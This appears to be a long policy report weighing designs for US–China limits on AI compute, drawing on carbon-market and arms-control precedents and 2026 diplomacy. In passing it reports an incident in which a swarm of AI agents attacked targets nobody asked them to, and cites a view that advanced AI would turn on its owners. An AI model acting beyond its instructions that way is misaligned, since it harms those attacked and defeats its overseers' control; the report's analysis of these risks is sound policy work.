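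The United States would hold about 10.8 million H100-equivalents and China about 1.5 million if Epoch AI's national shares applied to the world's stock at the start of 2026. American GDP was $30.8 trillion in 2025, and China's was $19.6 trillion at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which applies the same prices to goods in both countries, China's was $41.2 trillion, according to World Bank figures in DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead*. The table shows how many H100-equivalents each country could hold under two hypothetical limits, one at the present American ratio and one at the world average.

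| Permitted ratio | Measure of GDP | United States (millions) | China (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present American ratio | Market exchange rates | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| Present American ratio | Purchasing power parity | 10.8 | 14.4 |
| World average | Market exchange rates | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| World average | Purchasing power parity | 2.2 | 2.9 |

If the limit were set at the present American ratio of compute to GDP, the United States could add chips only as fast as its economy grew, while China could expand its stock four to ten times. If it were set at the world average, the United States would have to give up most of its chips. China's allowance would be smaller than America's if GDP were measured at market exchange rates, and about a third larger at purchasing power parity.

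Each government could reasonably defend the measure that suited it. Market rates better reflect what a country can afford, since companies buy chips on a world market, while purchasing power parity better reflects how much economic activity the chips would serve. Arguing for parity would be awkward for Beijing, because it would have to insist that China is the world's largest economy after decades of stressing in climate talks that it is a developing one. Market rates, however, fluctuate, and at the present American ratio a 10% rise in the yuan would add almost 700,000 H100-equivalents to China's allowance without any change in its economy.

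A limit of this kind also loosens as AI raises GDP. In *AI 2040*, GDP grows by about 85% in one year in the early 2030s. A constant ratio would let compute grow by 85% that year too, faster than under Nardo's growth-rate cap, and the new chips could then raise GDP again. The limit would be loosest once AI systems did much of the economy's work, when people who fear losing control of them would most want it to be tight.

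Newell and Pizer's test for carbon also applies to compute. Tying a limit to GDP helps only if the limited quantity tends to move with GDP, and compute may not. In the last quarter of 2025, a government shutdown helped slow American growth to 0.5%, but the IMF reports that technology-related spending continued to expand strongly. One quarter is weak evidence, but a limit on chips tied to GDP would have tightened for a reason unrelated to AI.

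### Shares of a company's compute

The ratio rules that the AI Futures Project proposed in the summer of 2026 apply to companies and do not use GDP. A leading AI company would have to use at least 70% of its compute for inference (running finished models) for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, and publish the results of that research. At most 5% would remain for making models more capable. The percentages are examples, and the safety share would start at around 5% and rise only if that compute seemed to be producing safety work.

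The publication requirement exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost and give the results to its competitors. Companies could still withhold code that reveals how their best models work if auditors gave permission.

Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that the inference was for customers. They would also have to stop customers from using a company's model to generate training data and then selling that data back to the company. The project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

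The rule limits the share of compute that goes to research, but not the amount. The table applies the proposed shares to OpenAI's compute stock at the end of 2025, in thousands of H100-equivalents, and assumes the stock grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | Total | Outside customers (70%) | Published safety research (25%) | Everything else (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | 1,190 | 425 | 85 |
| 1 | 4,250 | 2,975 | 1,063 | 213 |
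| 2 | 10,625 | 7,438 | 2,656 | 531 |
| 3 | 26,563 | 18,594 | 6,641 | 1,328 |

OpenAI spent about half its 2025 compute on serving users. If the other half, 850,000 H100-equivalents, went to research and training, the rule would cut that to a tenth, or 5% of the total. Growth in OpenAI's total compute would restore the original amount in two and a half years. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% of total compute would. In that case, the recovery would take less than two years.

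Companies would also have a new reason to buy chips. To add one chip for capability research, a company would need to add 20 in total, with 14 of them serving customers. Customer demand would limit this expansion, but a company with enough paying users could increase its research and revenue together.

The AI Futures Project would respond by adjusting the shares. A government would measure the capabilities of each company's models, including unreleased ones, and raise the minimum shares if progress was too fast. Raising the share for outside customers to 100% would pause training. The project concedes that most of the delay from a constant percentage would come while models are still fairly weak, and it would prefer to slow progress later.

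The effect of a ratio also depends on which compute counts toward the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, so a rule based on ownership would miss most of their compute. Google owns its chips and divides them among its AI lab, its advertising and search systems, and cloud customers. If regulators counted all of Google's chips, 5% of the total could give the lab a large amount of compute for research.

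The project designed these rules for American companies, though it thinks an international version could look similar. If both countries applied the same shares, each could use the same fraction of its compute for capability research, so the American advantage would stay between seven and nine to one.

The US government has already written one rule on shares of compute, though for a different purpose. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) examines policies including the AI Diffusion Framework, an export regulation that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration later withdrew. Under the framework, American cloud companies that wanted a general license to build data centers abroad had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. The rule restricted where companies could put their chips but did not limit how many they could buy.

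*AI Cap-and-Trade* borrows a different kind of ratio from carbon markets. In several of these markets, regulators give a steelmaker free permits equal to its steel output multiplied by a benchmark for emissions per tonne. A company that makes steel more cleanly than the benchmark has permits left to sell. In the AI version, output is the number of operations a company performs for its users, and the benchmark is the power needed per operation.

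The scheme rewards companies for using efficient chips but not for answering questions with fewer operations. If a company halved the operations it needed for each answer, its measured output would halve, and eventually so would its allowance. Doubling its operations at benchmark efficiency would eventually double its allowance. The paper includes a proof that trading reduces computation, but the proof treats each company's allowance as fixed, while the allocation formula lets it grow with use. The scheme also exempts training, so it would be a poor model for limiting the development of more capable systems.

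### A later peak for the trailing country

Under a deferred compute peak, a hypothetical adaptation of China's emissions peaking pledge, the leading power would stop adding compute first and the trailing power would stop later. The nearest published plan, *AI 2040*, gives Chinese companies time to catch up, but it raises a single ceiling on capability for both countries and does not require the United States to stop before China.

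Suppose again that the leading country holds 100 units of compute and the trailing country 20. This time the leader stops now, and the trailing country may grow until it catches up. If its compute grows 58% a year, that takes about three and a half years. The table gives the time to parity for other starting ratios and growth rates.

| Leader's initial advantage | Years to parity at 58% a year | At 100% a year | At 150% a year |
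|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 7 to 1 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 9 to 1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

If the leader's compute stays fixed and the trailing country doubles its own each year, a sevenfold gap closes in less than three years, compared with more than eight if the leader keeps growing by 58% a year. Total compute is also bounded, and in the example it rises from 120 units to 200 and stays there.

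That bound depends on stating the level at which the trailing country must stop. China's climate pledge set a date without a level, and the same omission would matter far more for compute, which grows much faster than emissions. If the trailing country could grow for five years without a stated level, it would end with 200 units if its compute grew 58% a year, 640 if it doubled each year, and more than 1,900 if it grew 150% a year, while the leader would still have 100. A leading power would be foolish to accept that, so a workable version would have to specify the level, probably parity.

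The leader's stopping date also matters. If the leader had a year's notice and used it to expand 2.5-fold, it would stop at 250 units. A trailing country growing at 58% throughout would need about five and a half years to reach parity instead of three and a half.

Leaving the date or level of a limit open gives both sides a reason to stockpile chips. If negotiators plan to base a country's permanent limit on what it holds at its peak, every extra chip it buys beforehand raises the limit by one. Chinese provinces had a similar incentive to build coal plants before the emissions peak. Stockpiling chips should be less attractive, because they are useful for only a few years, while coal plants last for decades. But if the limit is a number of H100-equivalents, the country can replace old chips with new ones and permanently keep the allowance it gained by buying early.

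Huawei, China's largest chip designer, has already stockpiled chip components on a large scale. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies, the silicon pieces that do the computing in its AI chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of American export controls. This "die bank" sustained Huawei's chip production through 2024 and 2025. Huawei was preparing for a shortage rather than a treaty, but inspectors who counted only finished chips would miss a similar reserve.

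A country could also buy a large stock of chips quickly if the rules allowed it. After the United States began allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, Chinese buyers reportedly ordered more than two million, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Filling those orders would more than double China's stock, as estimated by Epoch AI.

Without such imports, the right to keep growing might be of little use to China. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's production, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projected that the computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. China would need more than nine million additional H100-equivalents to match the present American stock. But if American companies stopped expanding, Nvidia would lose most of its market at home and press Washington to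 let it sell to China. A deferred peak might therefore weaken the export controls that now maintain the American lead.

Washington would also object to parity itself, as it would under an unequal growth-rate cap. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to attract China are also the most likely to make a deal unacceptable in Washington. A member of the AI Futures Project writes that the trailing side generally has more reason to want a deal than the leader. A deferred peak makes the problem especially plain because the leader makes its concession at the start, years before the trailing country does.

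### One ceiling for everyone

An absolute limit can have the same effect as a deferred peak. If every country had to stay at or below the present American stock of chips, the United States would have to stop expanding now and China could grow until it drew level, just as it could under an agreement that let it peak at parity. A trailing power that wanted to catch up might prefer this limit to a growth-rate cap or a share rule, both of which would preserve its disadvantage.

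A common ceiling can also be too high to have much effect. *AI 2040* includes worldwide limits on the number of chips for different kinds of inference. The highest is 100 billion H100-equivalents, for inference with no guarantee that providers will delete users' data. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the world's whole stock of chips would take more than nine years to reach that figure.

The best-known proposals for a fixed ceiling limit the size of a training run instead of the stock of chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations and require safeguards, such as outside audits, for those above 10^21. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), argues that the cap would end the race between companies while leaving most AI innovation alone.

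The draft treaty bans developing, possessing or using systems above the ceiling. By published estimates, GPT-4's training compute was already more than 20 times the ceiling, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it. The treaty relies at first on governments to report their own large concentrations of hardware, and obliges them to negotiate an inspection agency later.

A longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft sets the same ceiling of 10^24 operations for new training runs. Runs above 10^22 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models, including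 the 50 to 100 that already exceeded the ceiling in mid-2025, but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a registered facility. A cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach the level that requires approval and about two years to reach the ceiling. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but that clusters of fewer than 100 would be hard to find.

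Such a ceiling would require the leading country to give up more than the trailing one. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times the limit, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24, three times the limit. Developers in both countries would face the same maximum, and Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below what countries already have.

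The United States would still have far more chips for running experiments and serving customers. If all its chips worked on one training run at 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10^24 operations in about four minutes. China's chips would take about half an hour.

The agreement allows chip production to continue, so total compute could keep growing. Its governing council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, could limit annual production to prevent stockpiling. The council acts by consensus, so either country could block such a limit.

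Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed ceiling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the ceiling five years from now would match one that used about 240 times as much compute today. Miotti's treaty provides for a yearly conference to review the ceiling, which he expects to fall over time. Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research that produces better algorithms, although their ceiling could change too. Governments would have to make a new concession each time they lowered the ceiling, and inspectors enforcing a research ban would have to monitor what scientists work on.

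### Freezing present holdings

A freeze is also an absolute limit, but it sets a different ceiling for each country. In the example, the leader would stay at 100 units and the trailing country at 20 for as long as the agreement lasted. The gap would stop growing in units, which no growth-rate cap achieves, but the trailing country could not close it. Under a common ceiling at the leader's present level, the trailing country could add 80 units.

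The AI Diffusion Framework came closer to a freeze imposed from outside. It gave each country in its middle tier, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, the same allowance of imported advanced chips for 2025–2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group. The United States was exempt and already held far more. Chips below a performance threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward the limit.

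A freeze depends more than the other designs on an accurate initial count, because that count becomes permanent. In *Chip smuggling*, Epoch AI draws on interviews, sales contracts and photographs of chips in China, and warns that some chips may appear in the evidence twice. Its low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as the customs-based estimate of China's whole stock. China would have to admit to smuggled chips to have them included in its allowance. If it left them out, it could keep them as a hidden reserve.

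Negotiators would also need a common unit. Epoch AI compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform, Scher and colleagues use 16-bit operations, and Miotti's treaty uses 32-bit ones. Chips differ in how much faster they work at lower precision, so the choice of unit would change countries' and companies' totals. Raw speed also doesn't reflect improvements in memory and in the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Under a limit on raw computing power, a country could replace its chips with better-connected ones and serve many more agents without exceeding its allowance.

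The table compares the designs, assuming that both countries comply and use their full allowances.

| Design | What it limits | American advantage over China | Is total compute bounded? | What inspectors must measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common growth-rate cap on stocks | Yearly growth in chips | Stays at seven to nine to one | No | Each country's stock, every year |
| Common ratio to GDP | Chips per dollar of GDP | Moves to about 1.6 to one at market rates, or to a Chinese advantage at purchasing power parity | No, it grows with GDP | Stocks, GDP and, at market rates, exchange rates |
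| Company share rule | Share of compute for capability research | Stays at seven to nine to one | No | What each company uses its chips for |
| Deferred peak at parity | The leader's stock now and the trailing country's later | Disappears if China can obtain the chips | Yes | Both stocks, including unfinished chips |
| Deferred peak with only a date | The leader's stock now and the trailing country's after the date | May turn into a large Chinese advantage | Not in advance | Both stocks, especially just before the date |
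| Common ceiling on training runs | Operations used to train one model | Disappears for the largest model but not for chips | No, unless production is limited too | Operations in each run, and any earlier model it builds on |
| Common ceiling on stocks | Total chips per country | Disappears if China can obtain the chips | Yes | Every large cluster, declared or hidden |
| Freeze of present holdings | Each country's chips at today's level | Stays at seven to nine to one | Yes | Starting stocks, including smuggled chips |

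## What China has accepted and refused on AI and arms

A freeze, a common growth-rate cap or a company share rule would keep the American advantage in compute between seven to one and nine to one for as long as it lasted. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, 2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to an AI slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.

A limit slows the leader somewhat but makes its lead safer, while the trailing country gives up its chance of catching up. The trailing country must also trust the leader not to use its advantage against it. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If Chinese leaders agree, few concessions would make up for coming second. China's climate record is consistent with this reasoning.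 While its emissions were growing quickly, it offered other countries only an intensity target and a peaking date, and it promised an absolute cut once growth had almost stopped.

The usual claim is that a trailing power accepts only limits of a certain form, relative or deferred. Salib's version is about the outcome of a limit. For compute, the two versions can conflict, because a common cap on growth rates is relative but would keep China behind, while an absolute ceiling on each country's chips would let it catch up. The difference hardly mattered in climate talks, because the relative targets China chose for itself also left it free to grow.

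### A slowdown paired with chip controls

No government has publicly proposed a compute limit to China. The closest thing to a test of how China would respond is its reaction to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei called for slower progress because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and because a swarm of AI agents in an incident involving OpenAI had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

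Amodei proposed a three-step plan. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The plan summary doesn't include a cap on compute. Amodei expected the coordinated slowdown to allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

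Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also wanted the US government to block sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad. His company, Anthropic, takes the same position in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, which urges the United States and its allies "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". Amodei's essay therefore asked China to join a slowdown later while the United States restricted its chip supply immediately. If Washington had followed this advice, the gap in compute would probably have widened before any joint limit began.

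Chinese officials and state media replied within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, used the word "contain" and called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to Stan, the commerce ministry described the essay as further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". However, ABC News reports that the ministry made similar remarks in response to a different American accusation, that Chinese companies had copied American models by training on their outputs, so the ministry may have been answering that accusation rather than the essay.

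Chinese commentators focused on the combination of cooperation and restrictions. Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei accepted that China's cooperation was needed while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Others doubted that American companies meant to slow down at all. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that "No company will actually slow down" and that each wanted its rivals to do so (quoted in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Ma thought American AI companies were calling for a slowdown because fast-improving Chinese models had made them nervous about keeping their lead.

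These reactions show that Beijing dislikes a slowdown paired with export controls, but not what it would think of a slowdown without them. In the remarks that ABC News and the Global Times quoted, Guo did not reject a limit on AI development, and China's minister of state security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Describing the difficulty from Beijing's side, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if the United States wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to advanced compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

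A clearer test would be to offer China access to chips in return for a limit on compute. If China refused, one could reasonably conclude that it objected to the limit itself. Until someone makes such an offer, China's statements can't show which of the two explanations is right.

### What the two summits produced

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. At the White House on September 24, Xi was more open to restrictions than Trump. He said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had written earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took to mean he still opposed guardrails.

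According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of what Trump prefers to call super intelligence, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to open a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident.

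China's foreign ministry issued its own one-page statement with few details. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the statement covers the same incident channel and November dialogue. Neither government's account, as these outlets report it, includes a limit on chips, training runs or total compute.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that the US-China dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller agenda on November 10, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. This agenda covered how developers and governments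 should behave and included no numerical limits or targets.

The second meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed AI guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" and says the two leaders talked about superintelligence without discussing its definition. Nobody has published a list of the guardrails.

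The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted people to be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The understanding rests on Bessent's account, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

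The leaders may have brought up limits on compute in private, but no public account of either summit mentions them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who thought the two sides might start with farm trade because AI and chip controls were so much more contentious.

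The United States already limits China's compute and can change that limit on its own. Chinese leaders therefore have some reason to ask what they would gain by accepting a second limit while the first remained.

### Arms control

Arms control offers better evidence than AI diplomacy about what trailing powers accept, because governments have negotiated over quantities of weapons for more than a century. Three cases are especially relevant, but only one clearly supports the claim.

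Japan accepted a fixed inferior position in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it 315,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers and allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70% of the American total, which they considered the minimum for defending their home waters. American codebreakers knew in advance that Japan would settle for 60% because they were reading its diplomatic telegrams.

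Japan had good reasons to agree. Its navy already took almost a third of the national budget, and the United States had the industry to build far more ships if the race went on. Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, concluded that his country would be worse off without a treaty. The Americans and British also promised not to build new fortifications at bases such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made Japan safer from attack.

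The ratio in this treaty differs from an intensity target because each navy had an absolute cap in tons, so Japan could not build more as its economy grew. In compute terms, the treaty resembled a freeze with unequal ceilings, a limit that a trailing power would be expected to refuse. Japan accepted the treaty because it received something in return and expected to lose a naval race.

Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio from the start, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave when the treaty expired two years later. In the talks on a replacement, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same absolute maximum for every major navy, which would have let its smaller navy catch up with those of the United States and Britain. Both countries refused, and Japan walked out in January 1936.

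The Washington Naval Treaty held for about fourteen years, and an AI agreement that prevented a race for that long would be a great success. But the treaty gave Japan 60% of the American allowance, while China has 11% to 14% of American compute. If compute were frozen at that level, China would have to accept a much larger disadvantage than Japan did.

China's signature on the nuclear test ban is the best example of a deferred limit. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. China kept testing for almost four more years while it finished developing a new generation of warheads. It last tested on July 29, 1996, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on September 24, the day the treaty opened for signature.

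The order of events matches a deferred compute peak, since the leader stopped testing first and the trailing power stopped later. But China stopped before reaching parity. By 1996 it had conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so the treaty made a large American advantage in test data permanent. Chinese leaders apparently decided that they had tested enough to build the weapons they wanted, and that a ban on all countries' tests was worth more to them than further tests of their own.

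China signed a treaty that locked in a disadvantage for itself, which counts against Salib's version of the claim. But the treaty is only a partial guide to compute. A country that wants to deter an attack can decide that a certain number and quality of warheads is enough, even if its rival has more. No amount of AI compute is as obviously enough, because companies keep finding profitable uses for more of it.

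The test ban has legal weaknesses too. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has not ratified it, and it has never come into force. Still, China has not announced a nuclear test since 1996.

China has refused to join any limits on the number of nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Trump wants a successor that includes China. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The Korea Times reports that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable or arms-control talks.

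The United States has roughly eight times as many warheads as China, which by coincidence is about the same as its advantage in compute. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join talks if the United States came down to China's level. This put off talks without setting a date. It also resembles Japan's demand in the 1930s, because both countries would discuss an equal limit but would not negotiate from an unequal one.

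China's stated reason may not be its only one. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. A common limit at that level would have let China expand its arsenal substantially, but China did not ask for one. It is expanding its arsenal, which the Pentagon expects to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030, and it says very little about where its weapons are. A treaty would probably have brought inspections, and a country with a small arsenal may depend more on secrecy to protect it. An agreement on compute would create a similar difficulty, because inspectors would have to count Chinese chips, including smuggled ones.

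| Case | Form of the limit | What the trailing power did | What the case supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Absolute caps at a ratio of five to three | Japan accepted, then left after asking for equal caps | A ratio between countries can work for a time, but resentment may end it |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Absolute ban, the same for everyone | China signed after finishing its tests | Deferral, though without parity |
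| US–Russian nuclear limits | Absolute caps on warheads | China declined to join while its arsenal was much smaller | Deferral, with no date |
| Human control of military AI, 2026 | Rule of conduct | China accepted, by Bessent's account | Neither ratios nor deferral |

None of these agreements tied a limit to GDP or to anything else that grows, so arms control offers no example of an intensity target. Japan's immediate acceptance of an absolute cap weakens the claim that trailing powers accept only relative or deferred limits. The evidence fits Salib's version of the claim somewhat better, since Japan and China both objected to unequal limits on major weapons, and Japan accepted one only while it thought the alternative was worse. But the test ban shows that a trailing power can accept a permanent disadvantage once it has enough of whatever the treaty limits.

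### Rules of conduct

China has been much more willing to accept rules about what countries may do than limits on how much they may have. Since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In Shenzhen it repeated with the United States and Russia that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It has also joined the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, which are absolute bans that apply equally to every member, with no ratios between countries and no later deadline for developing ones.

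Rules like these do not lock in any country's relative position. A country with one seventh of its rival's compute gives up no more than the rival does by keeping people involved in military decisions, and might gain more if the rival's AI is better. This probably explains why the two governments could agree on human involvement in the same week that Washington tightened its chip controls. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

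It is very hard to check whether an officer really considered an AI system's recommendation before approving it, whereas outsiders can count battleships from the air and inspectors could count most large clusters of chips. Putin said after the Shenzhen summit that nobody would be forced to comply with the decisions in the three-way declaration. An AI rule that nobody verifies could be similarly easy to sign and to ignore.

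A common ceiling on training runs would restrict a quantity, as an arms treaty does, but like the chemical weapons ban it would forbid every country the same thing, without placing any country above another. China might therefore find it easier to accept than a limit on its stock of chips, though no Chinese official has said so.

### Washington's consent

An agreement also needs the leading power to join, and the United States has often been the one to refuse. In July 1997, less than five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95–0 that President Clinton should not sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The same resolution opposed any agreement that required rich countries to limit emissions unless developing countries also took on specific commitments in the same period. The resolution was not binding, but two thirds of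 the senators voting must approve a treaty, and Clinton never submitted Kyoto to them.

The senators asked developing countries for commitments "to limit or reduce" emissions, not for equal cuts. An intensity target might have met that request if it slowed the growth of emissions. The senators objected to a treaty in which the other side's commitments came later or not at all. By that standard, the Senate might tolerate an agreement that let Chinese compute grow faster than American compute, as long as both limits began together. It would reject a deferred peak, in which the United States stopped increasing its compute first and China did so some years later.

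US presidents can make international commitments without Senate approval, but those commitments are less durable. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement on executive authority, and President Trump has since withdrawn from it twice. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether an American limit on compute would outlast the president who agreed to it, particularly if China had given up something permanent in return.

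Statements by American officials in 2026 suggest that American consent to a compute limit would be hard to get. The Straits Times reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That month the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. None of the three was responding to a Chinese refusal, because nobody had asked China to accept a limit.

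Trump's party lost control of Congress in November, which may change the politics, but not obviously in a way that makes concessions to China easier. After the three-way summit, the Senate Democratic leader, Charles Schumer, accused Trump of bowing down to America's adversaries.

Chip controls show most clearly what Washington wants. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy with a license. He added that they had ordered few because China was building its own chip industry. Earlier in the year, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million. The two accounts may describe different months, or Beijing may have discouraged purchases in between.

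If Chinese leaders now prefer domestic chips even when better ones are available, an offer of American chips would win less cooperation than it might have a year ago. But they may still want American chips and just not trust a supply that the United States can cut off. In that case, they could place a high value on a lasting guarantee of access, but the United States would find it very hard to give one.

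China's reluctance to accept second place is an obstacle to a compute agreement, but American policy alone would explain why there is none, even if China were willing.

### If the United States went first

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now thinks the United States should limit its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would avoid having to negotiate with China at the start, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. He expects that slowing the United States would slow China too, because much of China's progress builds on American progress. One measure he lists would require companies to use, for example, 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development.

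The obvious objection is that if American companies slowed down and China did not, China could catch up or move ahead, and the United States would have lost its bargaining power for nothing. Amodei wants a slowdown, but he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to close the gap if American developers stopped. That implies that China, without new American models to learn from, would progress at roughly one to two thirds of the American pace. If American companies slowed to half speed, the lead might therefore stay roughly constant. Stopping would give them about a year to see whether China followed.

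These figures are informed guesses, and they assume that Chinese companies would not speed up once they had to do more of their own research. But they suggest that a partial slowdown would be much less risky than a full stop. A rule on shares of compute would also leave American companies with all their chips. If China declined to match it, Washington could drop the rule and still have its hardware advantage, though its lead in models would be smaller if China had gained ground.

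Two precedents give modest support for moving first. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington naval conference in 1921 with a surprise offer to scrap 30 American capital ships, built and unbuilt. The offer depended on the other countries making cuts too, but it showed that the leading power was prepared to give something up, and a treaty followed within three months. The American halt to nuclear testing in 1992 is closer to what Kokotajlo has in mind, because it did not depend on China. China followed almost four years later, once it had finished its own tests. A delay that long would matter far more in AI, where the American lead is a matter of months.

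Kokotajlo compares his proposal with nuclear non-proliferation, where he also sees a leading power restraining itself to get a deal. He thinks the case for restraint is stronger for AI because advanced AI systems would probably turn on their owners under present conditions, while a nuclear arsenal is unlikely to. If he is right, the United States would benefit from slowing down first, whatever China did. American officials who put winning first evidently weigh the risks differently.

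Going first would also answer Ma's complaint that American companies want everyone but themselves to slow down. Salib and Goldstein are less willing to rely on setting an example, and argue that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. History offers some support for pressure, since Katō agreed to an inferior ratio in 1922 partly because he feared an American building program. But China has responded to American chip controls by building up its own chip industry, and it could respond to a trade threat in the same way.

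The United States might lose its lead even if China accepted the invitation. If China adopted the same rule on shares of compute, the gap in chips would remain, but Kokotajlo expects other countries to catch up with the best models. He wants this to happen so that no single company or government controls those models. Johnson and Bessent would see the same outcome as a defeat.

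## How much risk slower compute growth would remove

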